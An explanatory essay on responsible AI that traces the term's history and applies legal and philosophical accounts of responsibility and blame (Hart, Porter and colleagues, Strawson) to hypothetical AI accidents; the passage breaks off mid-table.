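# Responsible AI in practice: what law, social science and moral philosophy say about responsibility

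## What responsible AI is and where the phrase came from

Responsible AI is the effort to turn ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into roles, procedures and checks that people follow when they build and use AI systems. For example, a company might test a hiring program for bias against women before selling it, write down the program's known weaknesses and give a named manager the power to stop the sale. Governments and research funders also use the phrase, usually with wider aims. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) set out a method for scoring countries on how they govern AI. They define responsible AI as designing, using and governing AI in ways that respect human rights, keep people safe, include everyone and serve the public good. They add that principles cannot secure any of this without institutions, oversight and a way for people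 who are harmed to get redress.

The word "responsible" in "responsible AI" applies to people. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) argues that responsible AI places more responsibility on the people and organisations involved, who must answer for what an AI application does and for their decision to use AI for the task at all. She rejects the idea that it gives machines some responsibility for their decisions and so relieves people of it.

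People use the phrase more loosely than these definitions suggest. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a history of the field written for a British research programme, found it used for a research agenda, an aim that companies and governments declare, a desirable kind of product, and the whole community of people who work on these things. So when a company calls a product responsible, it may mean that the product has good effects, or only that its staff followed the company's own procedure.

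### The people and systems involved

A developer builds an AI system or model, and a deployer uses it on or for other people. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants and a hospital buys it to help hire nurses, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The applicants are the affected people, because the ranking can keep them from getting a job, though they chose neither the program nor its settings. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, such as a bank that writes and uses its own credit-scoring software. When the two are separate, each has only part of the relevant knowledge. The software company knows how it trained the program but does not see how a ward manager interprets the scores. The hospital does see this, but may be unable to inspect the training.

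*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a framework by computer scientists, lawyers and a philosopher, divides the possible actors into individual humans, institutions and AI systems. It identifies two features that set AI systems apart from ordinary tools. Engineers do not write complete instructions for a system that learns from data, so they cannot fully predict its outputs, and people increasingly hand decisions over to such systems.

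Both features are pronounced in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent told to repair a fault in a website may look up documentation, rewrite the code and run it without anyone approving each step. Even so, Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise places responsibility for flaws and harm with the developers and the organisations that deploy and operate the systems.

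### Responsible, ethical and trustworthy AI

Many writers use "responsible AI", "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" to mean the same thing. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) say they simply chose "responsible AI" over the other two, and Dignum lists all three as alternatives.

Writers who do separate the labels disagree about what to judge. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns the conditions under which people develop and use AI systems, from ethical AI, which concerns whether their decisions and practices conform to ethical principles. The distinction matters because people can develop a system carefully for a bad purpose. Tollon and Vallor warn that a system could meet the usual tests of fairness, accountability and transparency and still be profoundly wrong to use, because those tests leave out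 basic rights and justice.

"Trustworthy AI" is mainly a term of European policy. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, according to which AI deserves trust if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The group broke this down into seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. In July 2020, it issued a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves.

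*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper distinction, in which responsible AI concerns the process inside an organisation and trustworthy AI concerns results that outsiders can verify. It compares an AI system to a car, whose buyer relies on safety standards, tests, certificates and the model's accident record rather than the dealer's word that the factory followed good practice. The distinction helps the paper's case for independent certification of AI, but it holds without that proposal, because a file showing that a company completed its reviews is poor evidence of what the system then did to people. The paper also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

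Tollon and Vallor date the label "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms adopted it for their work on fairness, safety and privacy. Academics were already writing about "AI ethics", so the firms could have used that term. Tollon and Vallor suggest that the firms may have preferred "responsible" because it already sounds like praise and implies something an engineering team can finish, such as a checklist or a fairness benchmark, while "ethics" raises open questions about justice and the good life. This explanation fits the work the companies went on to do.

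### Two older roots

The concern is much older than the label. In the 1960s the computer scientist Donn Parker complained that people who entered a computer centre "left their ethics at the door". He pressed the Association for Computing Machinery, the American professional society, to adopt guidelines for professional conduct, which it did in 1966. The philosopher Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in the 1970s for moral problems that computers aggravate, transform or create.

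His colleagues disagreed about how new those problems were. Deborah Johnson, who published a textbook on the subject in 1985, thought that computers created new versions of old problems, while Maner insisted that some could not have existed without computers. James Moor asked in the same year why computers should raise special problems. As Tollon and Vallor recount it, he answered that people can shape a computer to do anything describable as inputs, outputs and logical operations, so computers keep creating situations for which nobody has yet made a policy.

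Computer ethics gave responsible AI the idea that people who build a system owe something to those it affects, but its practical side dealt mainly with the individual professional. Donald Gotterbarn, who led work on the society's 1992 code of ethics, wanted to limit the subject to actions within that professional's control. That leaves out much of what happens in a large company, where managers set deadlines and choose customers.

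The phrase's other root is European research policy, which started from the research process instead of the individual. According to *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from the REF, the British assessment of university research, the European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around "responsible research and innovation" as part of Horizon 2020, its funding strategy. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten then gave the idea a method, which they worked out partly on a project in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Under this approach, scientists and funders are meant to consider the effects of a technology while they can still change it.

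It also brought an ambiguity into responsible AI. René von Schomberg, one of its main theorists, tied responsibility for modern innovations more to the properties of the product than to its owners and creators. Tollon and Vallor object that this plays down the setting in which people use the product. The program that ranks nurses might do little harm if the hospital uses it to sort applications, but a great deal if the hospital uses it to reject people without reading their applications.

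### The wave of principles, 2016 to 2019

In the second half of the 2010s, several scandals over software for recruitment, facial recognition, criminal sentencing and voter profiling brought AI into public debate. Companies and governments responded by publishing principles. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop best practices. Schiff and colleagues counted more than 20 firms that had issued their own frameworks or principles by 2019. Google's principles included "Be socially beneficial" and "Be accountable to people".

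The standard survey of this wave is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016, and sorted the contents by theme. Eleven principles emerged. None of them appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
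| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

Jobin and colleagues called this a convergence, but they also found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. On transparency, some documents called for organisations to disclose source code, and others for them to disclose the limits of a system or the use of data. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

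Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability, and their own category for responsibility also included liability and "acting with integrity". Some documents named developers as the responsible party, while others named designers, institutions or industry. They also disagreed about whether to hold an AI system accountable as one would a human being. Sixty documents therefore agreed on the word, but a reader could learn little from that agreement about who would answer for a particular harm.

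The survey has limits. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, and the United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. No African or South American country appeared except through international bodies. The search covered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, as the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* notes, which may partly explain that absence. The list includes documents with "responsible AI" in the title from both PwC and Accenture, which are consulting firms, and this gives some support to the account of where the label came from.

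### From writing principles to applying them

By 2022 Dignum had counted more than 600 policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports on AI, and attention had begun to shift to what organisations did with them. Schiff and colleagues had complained in 2020 that the principles were vague, open to many readings and hard to translate into daily work. Tollon and Vallor cite a study in which only half of 24 large technology firms with guidelines had taken any concrete step to put them into practice. Critics began to use the term "ethics washing" for adopting ethical language for appearance without changing priorities or conduct.

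Some of the principles became law. The European Union's AI Act, parts of which came into force in August 2024, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess whether the systems comply with its rules before deployment. Several companies, however, scaled back their responsible-AI teams or commitments after the success of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a commercial race. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, though it kept an Office of Responsible AI, and Meta broke up its responsible-AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI products. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons.

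*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) questions whether "applying principles" is the right description of the task. It draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone believes in the cause. They still disagreed about what responsible action required, partly because technical choices involve ethical ones. For example, features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, so whoever selects the signs also decides who falls under suspicion. Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common such disagreements are, but they make it harder to blame every failure on insincerity.

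### Looking forward and looking back

Much of the confusion about responsible AI comes from the ambiguity of the word "responsible" in ordinary speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asking what a person is responsible for can mean asking what she did and whether she was at fault, or asking what her duties are. *Defining retrospective responsibility* uses the example of a child who spills his milk and is held responsible by his mother. This is backward-looking responsibility, which concerns something that has already happened. The mother also has a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to bring about or prevent something in the future. Hers is to look after the child, and she had it before the milk spilled. Milk may spill even when she has done everything a careful parent would do, and she may neglect her duty on a day when nothing spills.

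Responsible AI is mostly forward-looking, whereas legal liability and moral blame look back. Porter and colleagues connect responsible AI with the duties attached to a role, such as an engineer's or a manager's. Suppose the hospital checks its hiring program every month, and a rejected nurse then shows that the program marked her down for time spent raising children. The monthly checks are evidence that the hospital took its duties seriously, but they do not settle whether the hospital or the software company owes her anything.

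The two kinds of responsibility can also conflict. *Varieties of responsibility*, an article on innovators, treats it as evident that holding people responsible for product failures makes them less willing to learn about the defects and to take on duties for the future. Health officials in England have a similar worry. Porter and colleagues report that official guidance there tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. But such caution discourages findings about cause, which an injured person may need.

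Three questions follow. The first is what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of the word, and most published principles define none of them. The second is who can be responsible for an AI system when many people contribute to it and it may act in ways that none of them specified. The third is whether the practice of responsible AI makes anyone answer for harm. Law provides rules for deciding who must pay compensation or face punishment. Moral philosophers examine when a person deserves blame, especially how much control and knowledge the person must have had. Social scientists study what people inside companies and public bodies do with ethical principles, and whether those who see a problem have the power to act on it.

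## The different meanings of "responsible"

Hart separated the senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone on his ship. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the ship's loss. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He maintained that winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lives and goods lost. Hart ends by saying that the captain, who survived, is morally responsible for many deaths.

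The story uses "responsible" in several senses. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, labels each use with its sense. Hart recognised four: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility.

### Hart's four senses

The captain's responsibility for his passengers is a role-responsibility, meaning a duty that comes with a position. Hart used "role" loosely enough to cover an agreement between two friends on a mountaineering trip that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But when an officer tells a soldier to pick up one piece of litter, nobody would call that one of the soldier's responsibilities. Hart guessed, and Boxer finds it plausible, that people keep the word for fairly complex duties that need care over a long period. By that measure, a person's responsibilities would include watching a hiring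 program for signs of bias but not clicking "approve" on one of its rankings.

To be causally responsible for something is to be a cause of it, with or without fault. A storm can be responsible in this sense, and so can a captain. Hart noticed that the tense of the verb often shows which sense of "responsible" is meant. "He was responsible for the loss", said of a living person, describes what he caused, while "He is responsible for the loss" means that others may still punish him, blame him or make him pay.

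Hart's term "liability-responsibility" covers both legal and moral sanctions. It is clearer to call a person "liable" when they are subject to legal sanctions and "blameworthy" when they deserve moral blame, because a person can be one without being the other. A duty to pay can also arise when nobody has done anything wrong. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, gives the example of an insurer that must pay for storm damage to a house. Hart would have called this the insurer's role-responsibility.

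"Moral responsibility" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who says the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine means that it ought to do so. But philosophers who ask whether a person is morally responsible for an act usually want to know whether others can properly hold her to account for it, which is a question about the past.

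The doctors in the story were judging the captain's capacity-responsibility. Hart used this term for the ability to understand what law or morality requires, make a decision about it and act on that decision. The ability comes in degrees, so an illness can diminish a person's responsibility without removing it.

Gardner thinks Hart misjudged this last sense. In his view, a responsible agent is someone who can explain herself, either with a justification (it was the right thing to do) or with an excuse (it was not, but I had good reason to be so frightened). He argues that no law can confer this ability. A legislature could order courts to treat babies as responsible, but the babies would still be unable to explain what they did. If Gardner is right, a law that made an AI system liable for damages would not settle whether the system could explain itself.

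### Responsibility as a virtue

Hart also wrote that the captain behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage and was not a responsible person. He explained these judgements of character through role-responsibility, saying that a responsible person takes her duties seriously, thinks about them and makes a real effort to fulfil them.

Boxer argues that this is a separate sense, partly because "not responsible" and "irresponsible" mean different things. A passenger is not responsible for steering the ship, but that does not make him irresponsible, because only someone who has responsibilities can be irresponsible about them.

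Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, uses two children to separate the virtue of responsibility from the capacity for it. Jane, who is 8, gets herself up, makes her own lunch and does her homework. Her brother John, who is 17, skips school and can't be trusted to look after her. Jane has the more responsible character, but John has the greater capacity, so their parent blames him more when things go wrong. Vincent concludes that a person can have the virtue just by being earnestly willing to do the right thing and having a history that shows it. She disagrees with the philosopher Garrath Williams, who thinks a responsible person must also be able to judge between competing demands.

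Their dispute is about individuals, but a similar one arises for companies. Suppose a software company has sincere staff and a clean record, but employs nobody who knows how to test a program for bias. It would be responsible by Vincent's standard but not by Williams's. Williams's standard is more useful to an applicant whom the program might wrongly reject.

The virtue of responsibility also covers more than an employer can write into a job description. *Varieties of responsibility*, by van de Poel and Sand, allows for responsibilities that go beyond duty, and treats the willingness to take responsibility as crucial for innovators. An engineer shows that willingness when she reports a fault she has found in another team's model, though her job does not require her to.

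### How one sense depends on another

Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six senses of "responsible" and explains how judgements about one affect judgements about another. These are Hart's four, the virtue of responsibility, and outcome-responsibility, which a person has when an event counts as her doing. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises the connections, which the captain's case illustrates. The captain could control himself, so he could have a captain's duties. His drinking helped to sink the ship, and he had a duty to keep it safe, so its loss counts as his doing. That makes him a candidate for punishment, and his irresponsible character affects how heavy the punishment should be.

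The captain's duty justifies singling him out and saying the loss was his doing. It isn't enough that he helped cause the loss, because every event has many causes. The storm and the shipowner's decision to hire him also contributed.

Vincent finds that this reasoning requires people to set standards for which incapacities excuse someone, which duties belong to a role, and what burdens a wrongdoer should bear. Facts about the event do not settle these standards. Two investigators could therefore agree on everything in an AI system's activity log and still disagree about who was responsible for the harm.

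### Who is responsible, how, and for what

Porter and colleagues turn these distinctions into a method for analysing accidents involving AI. They start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and list the possibilities for each part. The actor may be an AI system, an individual human or an institution, and may be responsible in four senses: causal, role, legal liability and moral. They leave out capacity, which they assume people have, and treat virtue as closely tied to role.

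There are seven kinds of occurrence. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of an AI system, which the framework marks with an asterisk. A "decision\*" is an output such as a classification or a plan, an "action\*" is a physical manoeuvre, and an "omission\*" is a failure to produce an output. Another three are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. The last kind is a consequence, such as an injury or a collision.

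In the hospital example, the program's low score for a nurse is a decision\*, the hospital's purchase of the program is a decision, and a manager's failure to read her application is an omission. Her not getting the job is a consequence. The manager may be to blame for not reading the application but not for the score.

Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two stages. An occurrence is morally attributable to an actor who caused it, could have chosen not to and could have foreseen the consequences. The second stage, which they call "moral accountability", amounts to blameworthiness. It requires that the actor also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people ordinarily owe each other.

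### A test for causes

An actor is causally responsible for an occurrence if the actor was one of its causes, even if not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest deciding this with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A condition passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, building on Mackie's work and on a nearly identical test by Hart and Honoré.

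Suppose a self-driving warehouse cart has two safeguards against hitting people. A camera makes it brake when someone is ahead, and a separate distance sensor cuts the motor. One day the camera lens is dirty, the distance sensor has a loose wire, and the cart hits a worker. The moving cart, the worker in its path, the dirty lens and the loose wire were together enough for the collision. Without the dirty lens, the rest would not have been enough, because the camera would have stopped the cart. The same is true of the loose wire, so both faults are causes. The cart's colour is not a cause, because the other conditions were enough without it.

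Lawyers often use the simpler but-for test, under which a fault is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This gives the right answer for the cart, but it fails when there are more faults than were necessary to cause the accident. Suppose a software error had also blinded the camera. Fixing either fault alone would not have stopped the cart from hitting the worker, so under the but-for test neither fault is a cause, which is absurd. Under the NESS test, the dirty lens is still a cause, because it is a necessary part of the original set of conditions, which was sufficient without the software error. By the same reasoning, the software error is also a cause.

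Such cases are likely with AI systems that have several safeguards, each perhaps maintained by a different company. If every company could say that the accident would have happened anyway because of another's fault, none of them would count as a cause.

Porter and colleagues note that the test may need supplementing when two events look like cause and effect but both come from something else, as when a barometer falls before a storm. The test also does not settle what should follow from being a cause. The person who left the lens dirty, for example, may have been a cleaner whom nobody had told about the camera. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) distinguishes causation from legal responsibility and from liability.

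### When a duty is fair

Role-responsibility differs from the other senses because an organisation can create it by assigning it. For example, a manager can email an engineer to make her responsible for safety, but the email would not make her a cause of last week's accident. Porter and colleagues therefore propose criteria for judging whether the assignment is appropriate.

The duty should be clear, because people struggle to perform a duty they cannot identify. It should suit the context, which for safety engineers means putting the most effort into the most harmful risks. It should be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available. Expecting someone in a self-driving car to take over instantly fails this test. It should also not conflict with the person's other duties, as happens when a company requires an engineer to deliver a product on time but the product is not yet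 safe.

These criteria apply easily to ordinary corporate arrangements. Suppose the hospital makes a ward manager "responsible for the fairness of the hiring program". Nobody has told her what fairness means here, she cannot inspect how the software company trained the program, and her boss wants every vacancy filled by Monday. The hospital can truthfully report that it has named a responsible person, but her duty is unclear, beyond her power and in conflict with another duty.

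A bad assignment also affects who deserves blame later. If the duty was impossible to fulfil, it would be unfair to blame the manager for failing. Others may still blame her, which would put her in what researchers call a moral crumple zone.

### Which sense requires which

Porter and colleagues set out which kinds of responsibility an actor must have before another kind can apply:

| Kind of responsibility | Necessary for |
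|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Liability and moral attributability |
| Role-responsibility: a legal duty | Liability |
| Role-responsibility: a moral duty, or a general moral standard | Blameworthiness |

Proving that a company's software caused an injury is not enough to show that the company is liable, nor is proving that it had a duty to prevent such injuries. A negligence claim also requires that the company breached that duty. People should find it easier to look for causes after an accident if they remember that naming a cause is not an accusation.

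The table fits negligence better than it fits the law as a whole. Porter and colleagues mention vicarious liability, under which an employer, for example, must pay for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer breached no duty of its own. They also qualify the bottom row, saying that a moral duty attached to a role is necessary for blame only where an organisation has assigned roles properly. Otherwise a company could protect its staff from blame by giving nobody the duty to check for harm.

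### The crewless ship

Porter and colleagues try out their framework on an invented accident. An uncrewed cargo ship is sailing between two ports under the control of an operator on shore. The operator sees that it is going to collide with a crewed vessel, but the connection fails before she can change its course. The ship switches to autonomous operation, in which an AI-based system combines data from cameras, radar and other sensors to avoid obstacles. Heavy rain is falling and salt covers the camera lenses, which nobody has maintained properly. The system fails to identify the other vessel in time. The other crew, who expect the ship to follow the international rules on avoiding collisions, realise too late that it will not turn, and several of them die.

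The collision-avoidance system is a cause of the deaths. Its task was to identify and avoid the vessel, and it did neither. Under the framework, an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, so the inquiry must go on to the people and companies involved with it.

The remote operator had a legal duty to steer the ship clear, and her failure to send a signal is part of the chain of causes. But she had no connection and could not have sent one, so the failure is not morally attributable to her. Porter and colleagues then ask whether she could have done something else, such as warning the other crew. If so, she may be to blame for not doing it. The communications provider is responsible for the lost connection if it supplied poor equipment or neglected its service.

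The ship's owner is in a weaker position because it could have had the cameras cleaned and probably could have foreseen that neglecting them would raise the risk of a collision in autonomous operation. It therefore plausibly meets the conditions for moral attributability and might also face prosecution for operating an unsafe ship. The sensor manufacturer may share the fault if it did not consider how salt water affects a lens.

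A technology company engineered the collision-avoidance system, and the ship's manufacturer decided it was safe to install. Both knew, or should have known, that it would sometimes be exposed to salt and rain. Their duty is harder to define, because a system that learns from examples will inevitably misclassify some obstacles. Porter and colleagues ask, but do not answer, when engineers have done enough to make such a system safe and how much uncertainty regulators should accept. Until someone answers these questions, it is unclear whether the manufacturer breached its duty or merely had bad luck.

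Porter and colleagues assume that the victims' lawyer wins a claim against the manufacturer. They add that claimants may prefer to sue over the cameras, because proving that a lens was dirty is much easier than tracing a failure of the AI system back to somebody's mistake. So the company that is easiest to sue may end up paying, whatever its share of the fault.

Because the accident is fictional, its inventors could decide who had legal duties and which claim succeeded. In a real case, the companies would dispute both points. The framework is most useful for understanding the operator, who was a cause of the deaths and had a duty to prevent them, yet may deserve no blame. An inquiry that used "responsible" to mean cause, duty and blame could easily miss this.

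### Machines and companies as responsible actors

The framework rules out responsible machines partly by assumption. On legal responsibility, Porter and colleagues rely on the fact that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. A legislature could change that, as legislatures did when they gave companies legal personality. On moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do.

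The moral argument needs more support than Porter and colleagues give it. A program that compares several routes and picks one chooses in a loose sense, so they must mean something stricter by choosing, but they do not say what. If they mean that earlier causes fix everything the program does, some philosophers would say the same of people. Other writers they cite point to different things that programs lack, such as consciousness, understanding or reasons of their own. Gardner's account suggests another way to make the point. A language model can produce a fluent justification for what it did, but that does not show that the reasons it gives guided it.

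Many people outside law and philosophy do not share the framework's assumption that a machine can have tasks but never bear blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) examined how people assign responsibility to humans and AI programs that advise on or make bail decisions. Participants assigned tasks and obligations more to humans, but assigned causal responsibility, blame and liability to both to a similar degree.

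The similar liability scores for the human and the program are less striking than they look, because they may reflect reluctance to make either one pay. The study defined liability as a duty to compensate, and participants may have thought that no compensation was due or that a court or government should pay it. Although a survey cannot establish that a machine deserves blame, this one does show that an investigator who says "the AI was responsible", meaning only that it was a cause, risks misleading the public.

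Porter and colleagues also make their assumption for the practical reason that companies could otherwise avoid their own duties by shifting responsibility onto machines. This danger is real, but it does not prove that machines cannot be responsible. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm, so even a blameworthy machine would not excuse the company that built it.

Companies raise a different problem. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can have moral duties and deserve blame, but they reduce an institution's moral agency to that of its members, which they describe as a simplification. This works when a few directors knowingly approve an unsafe ship, but less well when knowledge is spread across a company. Suppose one of the shipowner's employees knows that the lenses are dirty, another knows that the ship cannot avoid obstacles without clear images, and neither knows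 both facts. No member could have foreseen the collision, so the company's blame may not be reducible to the blame of any member. Yet the company had all the information it needed and failed to bring it together. Philosophers who defend group agency would say that the company itself can be at fault.

However, reducing companies to their members helps keep the framework consistent. If a company could itself be a moral agent, something without a mind of its own could deserve blame, and it would be harder to exclude AI systems merely because they lack consciousness. Porter and colleagues avoid this difficulty by tracing all moral agency back to humans who can choose.

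### An ambiguous question about AI

A review of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* in the journal *Prometheus* asks what to do when AI does something illegal, and then asks, "How should it be held responsible?" The meaning of the second question depends on the sense of "responsible".

Whether an AI system is responsible for a harm depends on what "responsible" means. If the sense is causal, answering requires investigating what the system did and whether that contributed to the harm. If it refers to the system's role, the remedy may be to take a task away from it. If it means legally liable, an AI system cannot be responsible under current law, because it cannot owe damages. If it means blameworthy, the answer depends first on whether the system has the capacities that blame requires. Even calling the system's conduct "illegal" is doubtful, since the system has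 no legal duties to break.

The review then describes a proposal by Thorsten Schmidt and Silja Voeneky, two of the handbook's contributors, under which companies would pay into a fund to cover any damage before selling high-risk AI products. The proposal may be a good one, but as an answer to a question about holding AI responsible, it addresses only who would pay for the harm, not whether the machine deserved blame or who should have prevented the harm.

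## When a person deserves moral blame

Ruth and Clara are engineers at different companies. Each adapts the same freely available AI model into a program that recommends doses of a medicine. Neither knows that the model recommends a dangerous overdose for about one patient in 300. The usual check before release is to run the program on 1,000 randomly chosen patient records, which would reveal this flaw about 96% of the time. Ruth runs the check, but by bad luck her sample contains no record that triggers the flaw. Clara skips it because she wants to leave early for a holiday. A patient at the hospital that uses Ruth's program gets an overdose and suffers lasting harm. The hospital that bought Clara's program drops it after a week for unrelated reasons, and no patient comes to harm.

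Ruth's release caused an injury and Clara's did not, yet Clara seems to deserve more blame. Most moral philosophers would start by saying that a person is blameworthy for a wrong act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when something forces them or when they act out of ignorance. But he did not accept every plea of ignorance. He observed that lawmakers doubled the penalty for drunken offenders because they could have stayed sober and their drinking caused their ignorance. So Hart's captain could not have excused himself by saying that he was too drunk to notice the storm. FitzPatrick (2008) points out in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, however, that Aristotle left room to excuse ignorance of a law that is hard to know.

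### Control

If a colleague had used Clara's password to release her program while she slept, Clara would have had no control over the release. Many philosophers have taken control to mean that the person could have done otherwise. An old worry is that perhaps nobody could ever have done otherwise if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

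Compatibilists, who think people can deserve blame even if determinism is true, reply that an action can be caused without being compelled. Earlier events may explain why Clara skipped the check, but nobody forced her to. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, compares such a person to a sugar cube in an airtight jar. The cube is soluble even though nothing can dissolve it there, and Clara may likewise have been able to run the check even though she was never going to.

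Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that blame does not require the ability to do otherwise. In a version of his example adapted to Clara, her manager secretly plans to stop her if she shows any sign of deciding to run the check. She shows none and skips it for her own reasons. She could not have run the check, but the manager's plan had no effect on what she did, so the plan seems a poor excuse. Critics reply with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If earlier causes already fix Clara's decision, people who think determinism rules out blame will not agree that she is to blame. If earlier causes do not fix it, she may have been able to decide differently after all. Whoever is right, Frankfurt's example gives an investigator a reason to ask why Clara skipped the check, as well as whether she could have run it.

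### Knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with the case of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of four things: that he is starting the treadmill, that this is wrong (or has the features that make it wrong), that someone could get hurt, and that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was unaware of the first and probably of the other three.

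Blame requires something weaker than knowledge. Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he does not know that the powder is arsenic. But he correctly believes it is, and that seems enough to make him a murderer.

Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some think she must have foreseen the kind of event that happened, while others think foreseeing some harm is enough. The looser requirement suits engineering better, because engineers run tests partly to find faults that nobody has thought of. Clara did not foresee that the program would give overdoses to one patient in 300, but she could easily foresee that an unchecked dosing program might hurt someone.

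### Excusing an act and exempting a person

On one influential view, control and knowledge matter to blame because they affect what an act shows about the person's attitude to others. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) points out that if someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will feel a resentment in the second case that I will not feel in the first. Strawson sees resentment as a reaction to someone's ill will or indifference towards us. Indignation is the same reaction on behalf of someone else, and guilt is the corresponding reaction wrongdoers have to their own conduct. Clara wished her patients no harm, but skipping a safety check to start a holiday early shows some indifference to them.

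Strawson divides the pleas that soften resentment into two groups, which later philosophers call excuses and exemptions. Excuses include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who accepts an excuse still regards the person as a responsible agent, but as not responsible, or only partly responsible, for this injury. Ruth has an excuse because she ran the check and it found nothing.

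An exemption applies to the person. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and cases of severe mental illness. When people accept an exemption, they stop holding that person, temporarily or permanently, to the demand for goodwill they ordinarily make of each other. If Clara had skipped the check during a psychotic episode, her colleagues would stop treating her as someone they could reproach, for this lapse or any other, at least until she recovered.

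They would then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing a person as someone to manage, treat or train. People can also take this attitude towards a healthy adult for a while, for instance to help them make policy. A safety investigator does so when she asks how to redesign the release procedure so that an engineer in a hurry cannot skip a check. She can do this without thinking that Clara is exempt or deserves no blame. People already take the objective attitude towards AI systems, though some philosophers dispute whether it is the only fitting attitude.

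Strawson uses the two groups of pleas to answer the worry about determinism. Determinism, if true, would not mean that everyone who causes an injury was ignorant or pushed, or that everyone is mentally ill. He adds that people could not give up resentment and gratitude because of a theory, since these feelings are part of having relationships at all. A sceptic may object that this shows only that people cannot stop blaming each other, not that anyone deserves blame. Strawson thinks this objection misunderstands how deep the commitment to these feelings goes, but his reply will not persuade the sceptic. The difference between excuses and exemptions does not depend on settling that dispute.

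### Character, judgement and regard

Gary Watson argued in 1996 that moral responsibility has two "faces", attributability and accountability. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy explains that an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and that she is accountable for it if others can fairly sanction her for it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes this as the difference between being responsible and being held responsible. An act can be attributable to a person without her being accountable for it. Suppose Clara's company had told its engineers that the check was optional. Skipping it might still show that she is careless, but it would be unfair for the company to punish her.

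Shoemaker, in *Responsibility From the Margins*, divides responsibility into three types. He starts from people about whom others feel ambivalent, such as those with dementia, clinical depression or psychopathy, and argues that they are responsible in some ways but not in others. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins* sums up what each type assesses, and each has a rough equivalent among the senses of "responsible" already described:

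| Shoemaker's term | What it assesses | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | The virtue of responsibility, or the lack of it |
| Answerability | Judgement | Gardner's ability to explain oneself |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Blameworthiness |
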